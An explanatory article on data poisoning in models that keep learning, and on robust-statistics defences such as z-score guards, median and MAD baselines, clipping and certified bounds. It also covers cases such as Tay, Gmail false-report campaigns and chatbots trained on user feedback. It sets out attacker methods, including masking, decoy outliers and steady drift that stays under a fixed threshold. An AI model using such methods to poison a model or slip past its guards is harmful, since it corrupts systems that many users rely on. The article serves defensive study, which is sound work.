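# Outlier rejection and robust statistics as defences against data poisoning in online learning, and their limits

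## What is data poisoning when a model never stops learning?

Data poisoning means supplying a machine-learning model with chosen training data or feedback in order to change what it learns. Models that keep learning after release are especially vulnerable because anyone who can add to the data they learn from, often any user, can repeatedly try to influence them. A common defence is outlier rejection, in which the system scores each new item against a record of what normal data look like and does not train on items that differ too much. The scoring methods come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay close to the truth even when a minority of the data are bad.

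### Learning one item at a time

Many models learn once. Engineers collect a dataset, train the model on it and leave the result alone. In online learning the model changes repeatedly as new data arrive. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, work with perhaps the most basic method, online gradient descent, which takes one small step for every new example:

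$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_t)$$

The new parameters equal the old parameters minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss on the newest example. The parameters θ are the numbers that fix the model's behaviour, and the loss ℓ measures how badly the current model does on the newest example, z. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that would raise the loss fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The learning rate η, a small positive number, sets how far they move.

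The simplest case is a running mean. Suppose the whole model is one number, an estimate of some average, and the loss is half the squared distance between the estimate and the newest data point. The gradient is then θ − z, and the formula becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta\, z_t$$

which Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, use in a slightly more general form as their first example. With an estimate of 50 and a learning rate of 0.01, a new data point of 80 moves the estimate to 50.3. Each later step then shrinks what is left of that push by 1%, so a bit over a third of it survives after a hundred steps. A single bad item fades, in other words, and an attacker who wants a lasting effect has to keep sending them.

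An *update* here means any single item the learner may learn from, such as a data point, a thumbs-up, or a gradient computed on someone's phone. Large systems usually average many updates before they take a step, but an attacker who sent 2% of the batch still supplies 2% of the terms in the average.

The risk also depends on whose data updates the model. A shared model, such as a mail provider's spam filter, learns from many people and serves all of them, so whatever one contributor manages to teach it affects everyone else. Robust aggregation, which combines contributions by a rule such as a median, is meant to limit this. A per-user model, such as a phone keyboard that picks up its owner's vocabulary, learns from one person and serves only that person. Strangers ordinarily can't influence it, but if someone gets in with a borrowed phone or a stolen password, their input isn't diluted by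 data from many honest users.

### Poisoning is not evasion

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes, places poisoning in the training stage. It classes doctoring the inputs of a deployed model, so that the model gets them wrong, as a different attack called evasion.

Spammers use both evasion and poisoning. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by Google's anti-abuse research lead, describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several repeated attachments. The spammer added an invisible first one, full of reputable web domains, to get the message past the filter. This was evasion, because the filter didn't change and only misjudged one kind of email. Other groups try to poison the filter by reporting spam as "not spam" in bulk,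 so that it learns a new line between good mail and bad. If this works, it helps every later message too.

In online learning, the model is in use while it trains, so the same email can be both an attempt to get past the filter today and a training example for tomorrow. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) recognised early that the adaptability that makes machine learning useful in computer security also makes it vulnerable.

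### What the attacker can do

Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can do. The attacker considered here can only add data to the stream. They cannot edit or delete what the system has already stored, remove other people's contributions, or change the model's parameters directly. This threat model is narrower than the definition of Vassilev and colleagues, which also covers attackers who modify existing training samples, but it fits an ordinary user with one account or a few hundred.

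The attacker's share, ε, is the fraction of incoming updates that the attacker controls. Because ε is a share of updates, not people, a few very active accounts can hold a larger share than their number suggests.

The attacker may also know the guard, the rule that accepts, limits or rejects each update before the model learns from it. Wang and colleagues assume this throughout. They treat the guard as a set of acceptable examples that the attacker knows, and anything the attacker sends must fall inside that set to have any effect. The assumption is useful because a defence that works only while it is secret is weak, and such secrets leak. Bose and colleagues note that an attacker with enough side knowledge can infer a model's hidden parameters from its predictions alone.

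A static attacker prepares all the poison before training begins and cannot revise it, while an adaptive attacker watches the learner and chooses each update based on what has happened so far. If honest data have just pulled the running mean back towards 50, an adaptive attacker can see that and push again, whereas a static attacker would have had to guess in advance. Bose and colleagues report that earlier work had already shown that adaptive attackers can be significantly more powerful, yet the existing robustness proofs they surveyed dealt with static ones. The adaptive attacker seems the right one to worry about for a model that takes feedback from the public, because attackers can watch the model by using the product.

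Wang and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction. Their "semi-online" attacker knows the entire clean stream in advance, can insert a limited number of examples anywhere in it, and cares only about the final model. Their "fully-online" attacker knows only past data, can add examples only at fixed moments, and wants the model to perform badly throughout. No real attacker knows future data, so the semi-online attacker is a mathematical convenience. It is a harder test than a defence would face in practice, so a defence that fails against it might still work tolerably well.

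Some attackers want to do general damage, while others want a targeted change. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated both in 2008 on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter. Their attack made the filter useless with access to only 1% of the training messages. They sent spam stuffed with long runs of words that appear in legitimate mail, so the filter came to associate those words with spam and began blocking good messages. A more focused version stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. General damage usually shows up in the standard accuracy figures, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, whereas a targeted change affects only a few cases and can leave those figures almost unchanged.

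### Huber's contamination model

The statistician Peter Huber supplied the usual mathematical description of a partly poisoned stream:

$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,Q$$

P is the distribution of honest data, Q is any distribution the attacker chooses, and P_ε is the mixture the learner receives. Each item comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε, and the learner isn't told which. This model suits security because it limits how often the attacker contributes data but not what that data can be. Bose and colleagues adapt it to online learning by letting the attacker choose a new data point at every step, after seeing everything that has happened so far.

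A short calculation with the running mean shows why that freedom is dangerous. Let the honest data average μ and let the attacker always send the same value a. Over time the estimate settles around the mean of the mixture:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu + \varepsilon\, a = \mu + \varepsilon\,(a-\mu)$$

An attacker shifts an unguarded mean by their share of the data multiplied by the distance between their values and the honest average. If honest data averages 50 and the attacker supplies 1% of the data, sending 1,050 every time shifts the estimate to 60, and sending 100,050 shifts it to 1,050. The shift has no upper limit, however small the attacker's share, because the attacker can compensate by sending more extreme values.

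### Systems that already learn from their users

The best-known incident involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the claim on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot. Within 24 hours, a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" led Tay to post offensive tweets, and Microsoft took it offline.

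Tay is a murkier example than its fame suggests, though. Microsoft never explained in that account how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that people told the bot to "repeat after me", and that Tay both parroted the phrases and learned them. Parroting on its own involves no learning, so it is hard to tell how much of the episode was poisoning. Gmail offers a cleaner case. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, Bursztein counted at least four large-scale malicious attempts to skew its spam classifier through false reports. (He does not give figures for how far, if at all, the classifier moved.)

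Learning from users has since spread to large language models. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a chatbot on heart-shaped "Love" reactions. The team first trained a reward model, which predicts how likely a reply is to receive a heart, and then trained the chatbot to produce replies that scored highly on this model and on separate measures of helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. It also said goodbye more often, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The proportion of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn.

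That happened without an attacker. But the same report calls user feedback "occasionally adversarial", and it says that the team did no major filtering of the reward model's training data and kept adversarial examples in, relying on the safety score to compensate. The sparsity of the signal is also a concern, because resampling can magnify an attacker's share of the data. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, and the team sampled so that hearts made up 10% of the training set. As a hypothetical example (Han and colleagues report no such attack), suppose there are a million ordinary messages, a thousand of them with hearts, and an attacker adds a hundred messages and gives every one a heart. The attacker has sent 0.01% of the messages but about 9% of the hearts, and after resampling would hold roughly 0.9% of the training data, some ninety times the original share. The relevant ε is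 therefore the poisoned fraction of the data after resampling.

Another Meta team became more cautious. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, refined the model behind user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions, using data from internal testers and from the public. They trained models to predict whether a user would carry on chatting or give a thumbs-up, and concluded that such models are "unsuitable for direct optimization in online RL", where RL is reinforcement learning, training by reward. Their reasons were these:

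- People often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over useful questions.
- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery is common, and the predictor learns to reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative signals differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can score well by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
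- The mood of earlier turns leaks into the score for the latest one.

In an earlier failure, the team's reward model, trained on user traffic, scored version 12 above its predecessor about 71% of the time, while one measure of how deeply real users engaged fell by 2.9%. Afterwards the team used the predicted signals only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies, which then served as training examples. These objections all concern honest users, so they are not evidence of poisoning, but they do suggest that user feedback can easily skew a model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one ordinary user's prompts and votes can plant false facts in the model for all its users.

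Other developers have gone ahead with direct optimisation. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the programming tool Cursor retrains its shared coding model, Composer, on what live users do with the model's work. The team tests each new version before release and can release one as often as every five hours. They are also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations. That would move Composer somewhat closer to the per-user case, because each person would supply a larger share of the training stream when fewer people shared a model.

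### Why systems test for outliers

A model that keeps learning can take in too much data for people to check before it trains. Each of Composer's five-hour cycles begins with billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, ten thousand people reading 250 words a minute would need the full five hours just to read one billion tokens. Nie and colleagues found their daily traffic too large even to train on in full, let alone to check by hand.

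So operators instead check whether each update looks normal, which is easier. Vassilev and colleagues state the premise behind such filtering, which is that poisoned samples typically differ from the regular samples that no attacker controls. The operator stores a baseline, an estimate of where normal updates lie and how widely they spread, and compares each new update with it. In the running-mean example, the damage was the attacker's share times distance. The operator may not know the attacker's share, but can measure the distance for every update before the model learns from it.

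## How does a z-score guard work, and why do statisticians prefer the median?

A z-score guard calculates how many standard deviations each incoming update lies from the mean of normal updates. This number is the update's z-score, and the guard rejects the update if it is too high. The standard deviation measures spread and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If normal updates average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, an update at 60 has a z-score of 2 and an update at 80 has a z-score of 6. A guard with a threshold of 3 accepts the update at 60 and rejects the one at 80.

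### From an update to a score

A z-score guard scores a single number, but most updates contain many. The gradient of a language model has one entry for every parameter, often billions. Engineers usually reduce it to its length, or gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and indicates how far the update would move the model's parameters. A guard can also score the loss on the new example, or the distance between the update and the average of recent ones. All of these reductions lose information. For example, two gradients of equal length can move the parameters in opposite directions, but a guard that uses only the norm gives them the same score.

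Next comes the baseline. Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *ZClip*, set out a complete guard of this kind for gradient norms in language-model training. Writing x for the newest number, m for the running mean and s for the running standard deviation, the guard computes

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - m_{t-1}}{s_{t-1}}$$

and then brings the baseline up to date:

$$m_t = \alpha\, m_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,x_t$$

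$$s_t^2 = \alpha\, s_{t-1}^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(x_t - m_t)^2$$

(From here on, z means a score, not a training example.) The weight α sets how quickly old values fade. Kumar and colleagues use 0.97, so each step keeps 97% of the old mean and takes in 3% of the new value. This is the running mean from the previous section with a learning rate of 0.03, and about half of its weight is on the latest 23 steps. In the example with mean 50 and standard deviation 5, the update at 60 passes and moves the baseline to a mean of 50.3 and a standard deviation of 5.2. The method stores only these two numbers as its record of normal behaviour, which is much of its appeal when there are millions of updates.

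The guard has no baseline at the start, so Kumar and colleagues let the first 25 steps through unchecked and compute the initial mean and standard deviation from them. This is harmless if the only danger is a glitch, but if there could be an attacker, those first values would have to be trusted data.

The guard then compares z with a threshold, k. Kumar and colleagues set k to 2.5 and act only on high scores, because an unusually short gradient can't move the model far.

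The baseline moves because gradients tend to shrink as a model improves, so a fixed limit becomes too loose. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, engineers cap the gradient norm at 1.0 when the typical norm is 0.8. Later in training, the typical norm has fallen to 0.2, but a norm of 0.9, more than four times the typical value, is still below the cap and passes unchanged.

### Reject, clip, down-weight or quarantine

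When an update fails the test, the guard can reject it, so that the model learns nothing from it. It can also clip the update, pulling it back to the edge of the accepted region, down-weight it more the further out it lies, or quarantine it until someone has looked at it.

Suppose the guard accepts values from 35 to 65 and an attacker sends 1,050. If the guard rejects outliers, the attack has no effect. If it clips them, the learner receives 65. Clipping therefore lets an attacker who doesn't know the limits still get the most extreme accepted value through, by sending any value far outside the range. An attacker who knows the upper limit will simply send 65, which both rules accept unchanged.

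A better reason to clip is the way rejection handles honest data. A rejection rule accepts an update of 64.9 in full and discards one of 65.1, although the two are nearly identical. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973), a survey by one of the founders of the field, distinguishes methods that "bring in" outliers from methods that "throw out" outliers, and reports simulations by the statistician John Tukey that compared them. Hard rejection did about as well as the best alternatives when the bad data were far from the rest and clearly separate. It did considerably worse than many of the others when the data merely had somewhat more mass in their flanks than a normal distribution. Hampel preferred a weight that falls smoothly to zero with distance. One such rule lets a value's effect grow in proportion to its distance from the centre up to 2.5 spreads, holds the effect constant up to 4.5, and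 then lowers it to zero at 9.5.

Kumar and colleagues compared three ways of shrinking an outlying gradient. The first cuts its length to the threshold, the second cuts it to the running mean, and the third replaces its score z with k²/z, so a score of 5 becomes 1.25 and a score of 25 becomes 0.25. Cutting to the threshold let through one sudden jump in the loss, and the other two let through none. The k²/z rule also had the best results on two standard language tests, but the gaps were about half a point and I wouldn't expect all of them to reappear in a rerun.

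None of the three removes the update, so even the most extreme gradient still moves the model by a normal amount in its own direction. This is acceptable for a glitch but less acceptable for a poisoned example.

The guard also needs a rule for what to add to the baseline after an outlier. Kumar and colleagues add the shrunken value. Adding the full value would inflate the spread and loosen later thresholds, while adding nothing would bias the baseline low and make the clipping more and more aggressive.

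Quarantine takes the most labour, but it can reveal bad data that the other options miss. In *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a handbook for quality-control engineers, Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) recommend recording every outlier and looking for its cause. They give a hypothetical sample of twenty measurements near 7.5 with a single 17.64 among them. Investigators trace the 17.64 to a badly set instrument, then find that the same fault produced three other values that looked normal. For a model that learns from its users, the equivalent would be tracing a rejected update to the account that sent it and checking what else that account had sent.

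### How many honest updates does the guard stop?

The guard will also reject some honest updates that happen to be unusual. If the scores of honest updates follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them lie more than 3 standard deviations above or below the mean, so a guard with that cutoff would wrongly reject about 2,700 in every million. Reviewing those at one minute each would take 45 hours.

The larger a batch of updates, the more likely it is to contain a high z-score by chance. Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate that a single normal value has a 0.135% chance of lying 3 or more standard deviations above the mean, but that the largest of 40 such values has a 5.3% chance, and the largest of 100 a 12.6% chance. A guard that rejected a whole batch of 100 whenever one z-score reached 3 would discard about one clean batch in eight.

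All of these figures depend on the normal distribution, and real data often have heavier tails. Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit that holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

$$P\big(|X-\mu| \ge k\sigma\big) \le \frac{1}{k^2}$$

A value at least k standard deviations from the mean has a squared distance from it of at least k²σ². The average squared distance is σ², so such values can make up at most 1/k² of the data. For a threshold of 3, the limit is one in nine, or about 111,000 in a million. A distribution reaches this limit if one-eighteenth of the data lies 3 standard deviations below the mean, one-eighteenth lies 3 above, and the rest lies exactly on the mean.

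Most data fall well between these extremes. Hampel cites Harold Jeffreys's analysis of nine long series of careful measurements. Their errors resembled t-distributions with about five to nine degrees of freedom, which are bell-shaped curves with heavier tails than the normal. On such curves, roughly 7,900 to 11,700 values in a million lie more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, three or four times as many as on a normal curve.

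Kumar and colleagues tested their assumption that gradient norms are normally distributed. Early in training, between steps 500 and 635, the norms had a heavier tail on the high side and failed the statistical tests. Between steps 3,050 and 3,185 they narrowly passed, with a p-value of 0.0508 against the customary cut-off of 0.05. Passing with about 135 values is weak evidence about the far tail, the part that matters for false rejections. It is safer to run the guard on trusted data and count how many updates it stops.

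Raising the threshold reduces false rejections but admits more bad data, and even a threshold of 3 admits a lot. Iglewicz and Hoaglin consider contamination with the same centre as the good data and five times the spread. Only about 55% of it falls more than 3 of the good data's standard deviations from the centre, so the other 45% passes even though no attacker has tried to hide it.

### Masking: how outliers hide themselves

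The arithmetic so far assumes that the baseline describes honest data. Often the operator has to compute it from the same data that the guard is meant to check. Take these ten values:

9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 50, 50

The two 50s are obvious outliers, but they pass the guard easily. The mean is 18 and the standard deviation is about 16.9, so each 50 has a z-score of only 1.9. The outliers raise both the mean and the standard deviation, which lowers their own z-scores, an effect statisticians call masking.

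A larger outlier would not help the guard. Iglewicz and Hoaglin show that no value in a sample of n can have a z-score, measured against that same sample, above

$$z_{\max} = \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Their demonstration takes n − 1 identical values and moves the last one away by a distance of ny. The mean then shifts by y, which leaves the outlier (n − 1)y from the mean, and the standard deviation is y√n. Dividing the outlier's distance by the standard deviation cancels y, so the score is (n − 1)/√n however far away the outlier is. With ten values the maximum score is 2.85, so a threshold of 3 can never reject anything. The maximum first exceeds 3 with eleven values, when it is 3.02.

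Company lowers the cap further. If m of the n values sit together at one distant point, the same calculation gives each of them a score of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-m)(n-1)}{n\,m}}$$

For two outliers in ten, the cap is 1.9, so the 50s in the sample above already have the highest score they could get. In a large sample, the cap approaches √((1−ε)/ε), where ε is the outliers' share of the data. This equals 3 when ε is 10%, so if someone supplies more than a tenth of the data behind the baseline, all at one value, that value will always pass a 3-standard-deviation test, however extreme it is.

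If a guard adds an update to its running mean and standard deviation before scoring it, no score can exceed 1/√(1−α), which is 5.8 for α = 0.97 and 3.2 for α = 0.9. Scoring the update first removes this cap for a lone outlier, but does nothing about outliers that entered the baseline earlier. The formulas in the text of *ZClip* add the update first, while its algorithm scores first.

An extreme outlier can also hide a milder one. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give a sample of ten in which eight values lie between 0.89 and 1.11 and the other two are 0.76 and 2.34. The value 0.76 has an ordinary z-score of only −0.8, because 2.34 raises the standard deviation to 0.44. An attacker could exploit this by sending an extreme outlier as a decoy, but only if the guard computed its baseline before rejecting the decoy.

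### The median and the median absolute deviation

The usual remedy is to build the baseline from estimates that a few outliers can't move far. The median, the middle value once the data are in order, replaces the mean. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, replaces the standard deviation:

$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}\big(|x_i - \tilde{x}|\big)$$

Here x̃ is the median of the data. To compute the MAD, take each value's distance from the median, ignore the sign, and find the middle distance. For normal data the MAD is about 0.6745 of a standard deviation, so Iglewicz and Hoaglin rescale it to make the scores comparable:

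$$M_i = \frac{0.6745\,(x_i - \tilde{x})}{\text{MAD}}$$

They call this the modified z-score and suggest flagging values beyond 3.5, a cut-off they based on simulations with normal data.

In the sample with the two 50s, the median is 10. The distances from it are four 0s, four 1s and two 40s, so the MAD is 1 and each 50 has a modified z-score of about 27. In the sample with the decoy, 2.34 scores 25.7 and 0.76 now scores −4.7, so the guard catches both.

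The same thing happens with real data. In 1908 the statistician known as Student illustrated what became the t-test with ten patients' responses to two sleeping drugs, and textbooks later used the figures as an example of normally distributed data. Hampel lists the difference between the drugs for each patient. Nine of the ten differences lie between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the other is 4.6. The 4.6 has an ordinary z-score of about 2.5, which most guards would pass, and a modified z-score of about 5.6. The mean difference is 1.58 hours, while the dozen or so robust estimates Hampel tried all fall between 1.24 and 1.40.

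### Breakdown point and influence function

One standard measure of an estimate's robustness is its breakdown point, the largest fraction of the data that someone can replace with arbitrary values without being able to move the estimate arbitrarily far. The mean and standard deviation have a breakdown point of zero, because a single extreme enough value can move either of them any distance. The median's is just under a half. In a sample of ten, it takes five bad values to move the median arbitrarily far. The median absolute deviation (MAD) also has a breakdown point close to a half.

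The breakdown point deals with catastrophe and leaves out smaller errors. For those, Hampel introduced the influence function (he called it the influence curve), which measures how strongly a tiny amount of data at a point x pulls on an estimate T:

$$\text{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(P)}{\varepsilon}$$

This uses the contamination model from the previous section. The symbol δₓ means that all of the attacker's data is at the single point x. When the attacker's share of the data is small, multiplying it by the influence gives the approximate shift in the estimate.

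For the mean, the influence is x − μ, which grows without limit as x moves away from μ. For the median, it is constant. Adding a share ε of data anywhere above the median moves the median up past about ε/2 of the honest data. That distance depends only on how densely the honest data lie near the middle, and for normal data it is 1.25ε standard deviations. In the earlier example, an attacker with 1% of the data moved the average from 50 to 60 by sending 1,050 every time. If the honest data are normal with a standard deviation of 5, the same attack moves the median from 50 to about 50.06, and sending a billion instead of 1,050 would move it no further.

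The trimmed mean and Huber's estimator lie between the mean and the median. A 10% trimmed mean drops the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the values and averages the rest, so its breakdown point is 10%. A trimmed outlier still has some influence, because a high outlier that is dropped takes the place of a high legitimate value, which then stays in the average.

Huber's estimator uses the clipping rule to compute an average. It starts from a guess at the centre, moves any value beyond a set distance back to that distance, takes the mean, and repeats with the mean as the new centre until the estimate stops changing. Hampel gives 1.5 as a typical limit, which here means 1.5 times the rescaled MAD. In the ten-value sample the limit is about 2.2, so each 50 counts as a value 2.2 above the centre, and the estimate settles at 10.6.

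| Estimate | Breakdown point | Greatest influence, normal data | Result for the ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | unlimited | 18 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 10% | 1.60 | 15.1 |
| 20% trimmed mean | 20% | 1.40 | 10.3 |
| Huber's estimator (limit 1.5) | about 50% | 1.73 | 10.6 |
| Median | about 50% | 1.25 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | unlimited | 16.9 |
| MAD, rescaled | about 50% | 1.17 | 1.5 |

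The influence figures are in standard deviations of the honest data. The 10% trimmed mean does badly here because two of the ten values are bad and it drops only one from the top. An estimator's low influence doesn't protect it once the share of bad values exceeds its breakdown point.

A high breakdown point doesn't guarantee a good estimate. An attacker who controls 40% of the data and puts it all on one side can move the median by nearly a full standard deviation, though not arbitrarily far.

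### What robustness costs

The median and the MAD waste information when the data are clean. Statisticians measure this by efficiency, where an estimate with 50% efficiency needs about twice as much data as the best one to be equally precise. The median is about 64% efficient for large normal samples. For samples of 20 normal values, Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that the MAD is 35% efficient relative to the standard deviation. But when one of the 20 values comes from a distribution ten times as wide, the standard deviation's efficiency falls to 11% relative to the best available estimate, while the MAD's is 41%.

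Whether the median is the best choice depends on the job. The median and MAD are a sensible default for a baseline used to detect outliers, where resistance to them matters most. A lightly trimmed mean or Huber's estimator is often better for estimating an average from mostly good data, because both keep about 95% efficiency on normal data. Hampel cites a calculation by Tukey in which up to 10% of the data come from a distribution three times as wide as the rest. At 10%, the mean's efficiency drops to about 70%, below the median's, while a 6% trimmed mean stays above roughly 95% at every level of contamination up to 10%.

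Robust statistics grew out of concern about accidents, such as misplaced decimal points, copying errors and faulty instruments. Hampel thought that 5–10% wrong values in a data set was "the rule rather than the exception". The mathematics also applies to attackers, because Huber's model lets the bad fraction of the data take any values. The efficiency figures don't apply as directly, since they describe particular kinds of random contamination and an attacker can choose something worse.

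An exact median also takes more memory than a running mean, because it needs a window of past values instead of one stored number. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection to AutoClip, an older method that sets its threshold at a chosen percentile of all past gradient norms.

### When the MAD is zero

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is zero when more than half of the values are identical, because the median then equals that common value and more than half of the distances from the median are zero. The modified z-score divides by the MAD, so any value that differs from the common one, however slightly, gets an infinite score.

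User feedback can easily produce a MAD of zero. In the chatbot data that Han and colleagues described, only about one message in a thousand received a heart. If hearts are coded as 1 and everything else as 0, the median and the MAD are both zero. A guard that applied the formula literally would reject every heart, and with them all of the signal the system was meant to learn from.

The standard fix is to put a floor under the spread. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) adds 5% of the median to the rescaled MAD and sets an absolute minimum of 1 for counts and 0.02 for ratios. If a count has stayed at exactly 20 for some time, the spread is then 1 instead of 0, and a rise to 21 scores 1. Choosing the floor takes judgement, because a high floor lets an attacker make larger changes undetected, while a very low one brings back the false alarms.

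### Two recent guards

ZClip defends against accidental loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss that can ruin a model during a large training run. These spikes can happen without anyone sending malicious data. Kumar and colleagues report that the team behind PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, saw more than 20 of them, and each time went back to a saved copy of the model and skipped several hundred batches of data. Replaying the same batch didn't reliably bring the spike back, so the PaLM team suspected a rare interaction between the data and the state of the training process.

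Kumar and colleagues tested the guard by training a billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. Training produced 12 spikes without clipping, 6 with a fixed limit of 1.0, and none with ZClip or AutoClip, whose final losses were nearly equal at 2.18 and 2.20. ZClip thresholds from 1.5 to 3.0 suppressed every spike, while 3.5 and 4.0 each allowed one. At a learning rate of 0.003, training failed with the fixed limit but remained stable with ZClip, which reached the ordinary setup's best loss in over 35% fewer steps.

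ZClip also failed at 0.005. The gradient norms stayed high for so long that it clipped continuously, and training still diverged. A z-score guard handles brief departures from normal but is much less useful against lasting ones. None of these experiments included an attacker, so they show that z-scores can stabilise training but are no evidence that they stop poisoning.

TrackShield protects the software that follows cars and pedestrians from one camera frame to the next. It defends against an attack called SlowTrack, in which doctored images fill the tracker with phantom objects until it can no longer keep up in real time. The attacker aims to exhaust the computer and never changes the model's parameters, so this is not poisoning. TrackShield still resembles a guard for online learning, because it keeps a moving baseline and scores each new frame against it.

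Gu and colleagues monitor six quantities, including the number of tracked objects, its growth, and the share of objects that match from frame to frame. Each baseline is centred on an exponentially weighted mean, and its spread comes from the median absolute deviation (MAD) over a window of up to 120 accepted frames. Because a running mean is not resistant to outliers, they start it from trusted data and exclude frames with high anomaly scores. The guard adds up the six scores, counting only movements in the suspicious direction, and treats a total above 6 as an anomaly. It limits new tracks after one anomalous frame and deletes doubtful tracks if three of the last five frames were anomalous.

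The guard was very sensitive to its threshold. On normal video with no attacker present, a threshold of 6 lowered tracking accuracy by about one point, from 57.6 to 56.5. At a threshold of 4, the guard intervened on 99.8% of frames and accuracy fell to 17.4. Most of that drop came from the deletion rule, which removed every new track while the alarm lasted. A gentler version of the rule avoided the collapse, so the harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what the guard does after raising it.

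Under attack, the average time for the tracking step rose from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds. The statistical responses alone cut it to 44.2, but every frame still missed the 50-millisecond deadline for the full pipeline. Adding a fixed cap on how many objects and tracks the software compares at once cut it to 6.3, with 0.7% of frames late. The cap applies whatever the anomaly score is, so an attacker who evades the statistical checks still can't exceed it. However, the defended system still missed nearly every real object during the attack. Gu and colleagues made the attack images against the undefended system and did not test an attacker who tries to keep the anomaly score below 6.

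## How much damage can an attacker do under a fixed threshold?

A fixed threshold limits how far any single update can move the model, but an attacker can still send many updates that all push the same way. "Fixed" means that the operator set the baseline and the threshold from trusted data and never changes them, so nothing the attacker sends can shift the guard itself. (A baseline that moves gives the attacker a further opening.)

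### Small steps in one direction

Take a running mean with a learning rate of 0.01, and a guard that accepts anything within 3 standard deviations of the baseline mean. Measure everything in standard deviations from that mean, so that honest data average 0 and the estimate starts there. If an attacker sends 3 every time, the first update moves the estimate to 0.03, and after n such updates in a row it reaches

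$$3\,(1-0.99^{\,n})$$

The shift passes 2 standard deviations after 110 updates. In the earlier example, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, the estimate would have moved from 50 to 60 without any rejections.

Honest updates also move the estimate, but they fall on both sides of the mean and mostly cancel. With honest updates alone, the estimate fluctuates by about 0.07. The attacker's updates all fall on one side, and a guard that scores each update separately cannot detect that pattern.

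Usually the attacker has to compete with honest data, and the estimate shifts by about the attacker's share of the data times the threshold. With a 10% share and a threshold of 3, it settles near 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, or 51.5 in the earlier example. It gets nine-tenths of the way there in about 230 updates, only 23 of them from the attacker. This is a big improvement on the unguarded mean, which could be shifted without limit. Still, 0.3 is about four times the ordinary wobble, and the shift lasts as long as the attacker keeps sending data.

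The damage depends on the attacker's share of the last few hundred updates, because older updates have little effect on the running mean. An attacker who supplies 10% of a day's updates but sends them all in one quiet hour may control nearly the whole stream for that hour. With that much control, 110 updates are enough to reach 2.

A running mean can never leave the range of accepted values, because it is an average of them. Many models have no such limit. If a guard only caps the length of each gradient, 10,000 full-length steps in one direction move the parameters 10,000 step-lengths, while 10,000 in random directions typically move them about 100.

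### Spheres and slabs

How far an attacker can push a model therefore depends on the size of the accepted region and on which directions it leaves open. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies this for binary classifiers. It distinguishes fixed defences, whose accepted region doesn't depend on the poisoned data, from data-dependent defences, which estimate the region from all incoming data, including the poison.

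Both of the rules they tested use the centroid of each class, meaning the average of its examples. Write x for an example's features, y for its label (+1 or −1), μ_y for the centroid of the class it claims to belong to, and μ₋y for the centroid of the other class. The sphere rule accepts an example if it lies close enough to its own centroid:

$$\|x-\mu_y\| \le r_y$$

The slab rule looks only at the line that joins the two centroids, and accepts an example if it lies close enough to its own centroid along that line:

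$$|\langle x-\mu_y,\ \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which here measures how far x lies from its centroid along the line. The thresholds are r and s. The slab rule considers only this direction, which is the one that best separates the classes. A picture of a 7 labelled "1" may look ordinary, but it lies at the wrong end of this line.

### What a certificate promises

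Testing a guard against known attacks says little about attacks that nobody has invented yet. Steinhardt and colleagues instead computed a certificate, an approximate upper limit on the loss that any attack can cause. For a fixed accepted region F, it is

$$\min_\theta \Big[\, L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \rho \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y) \Big]$$

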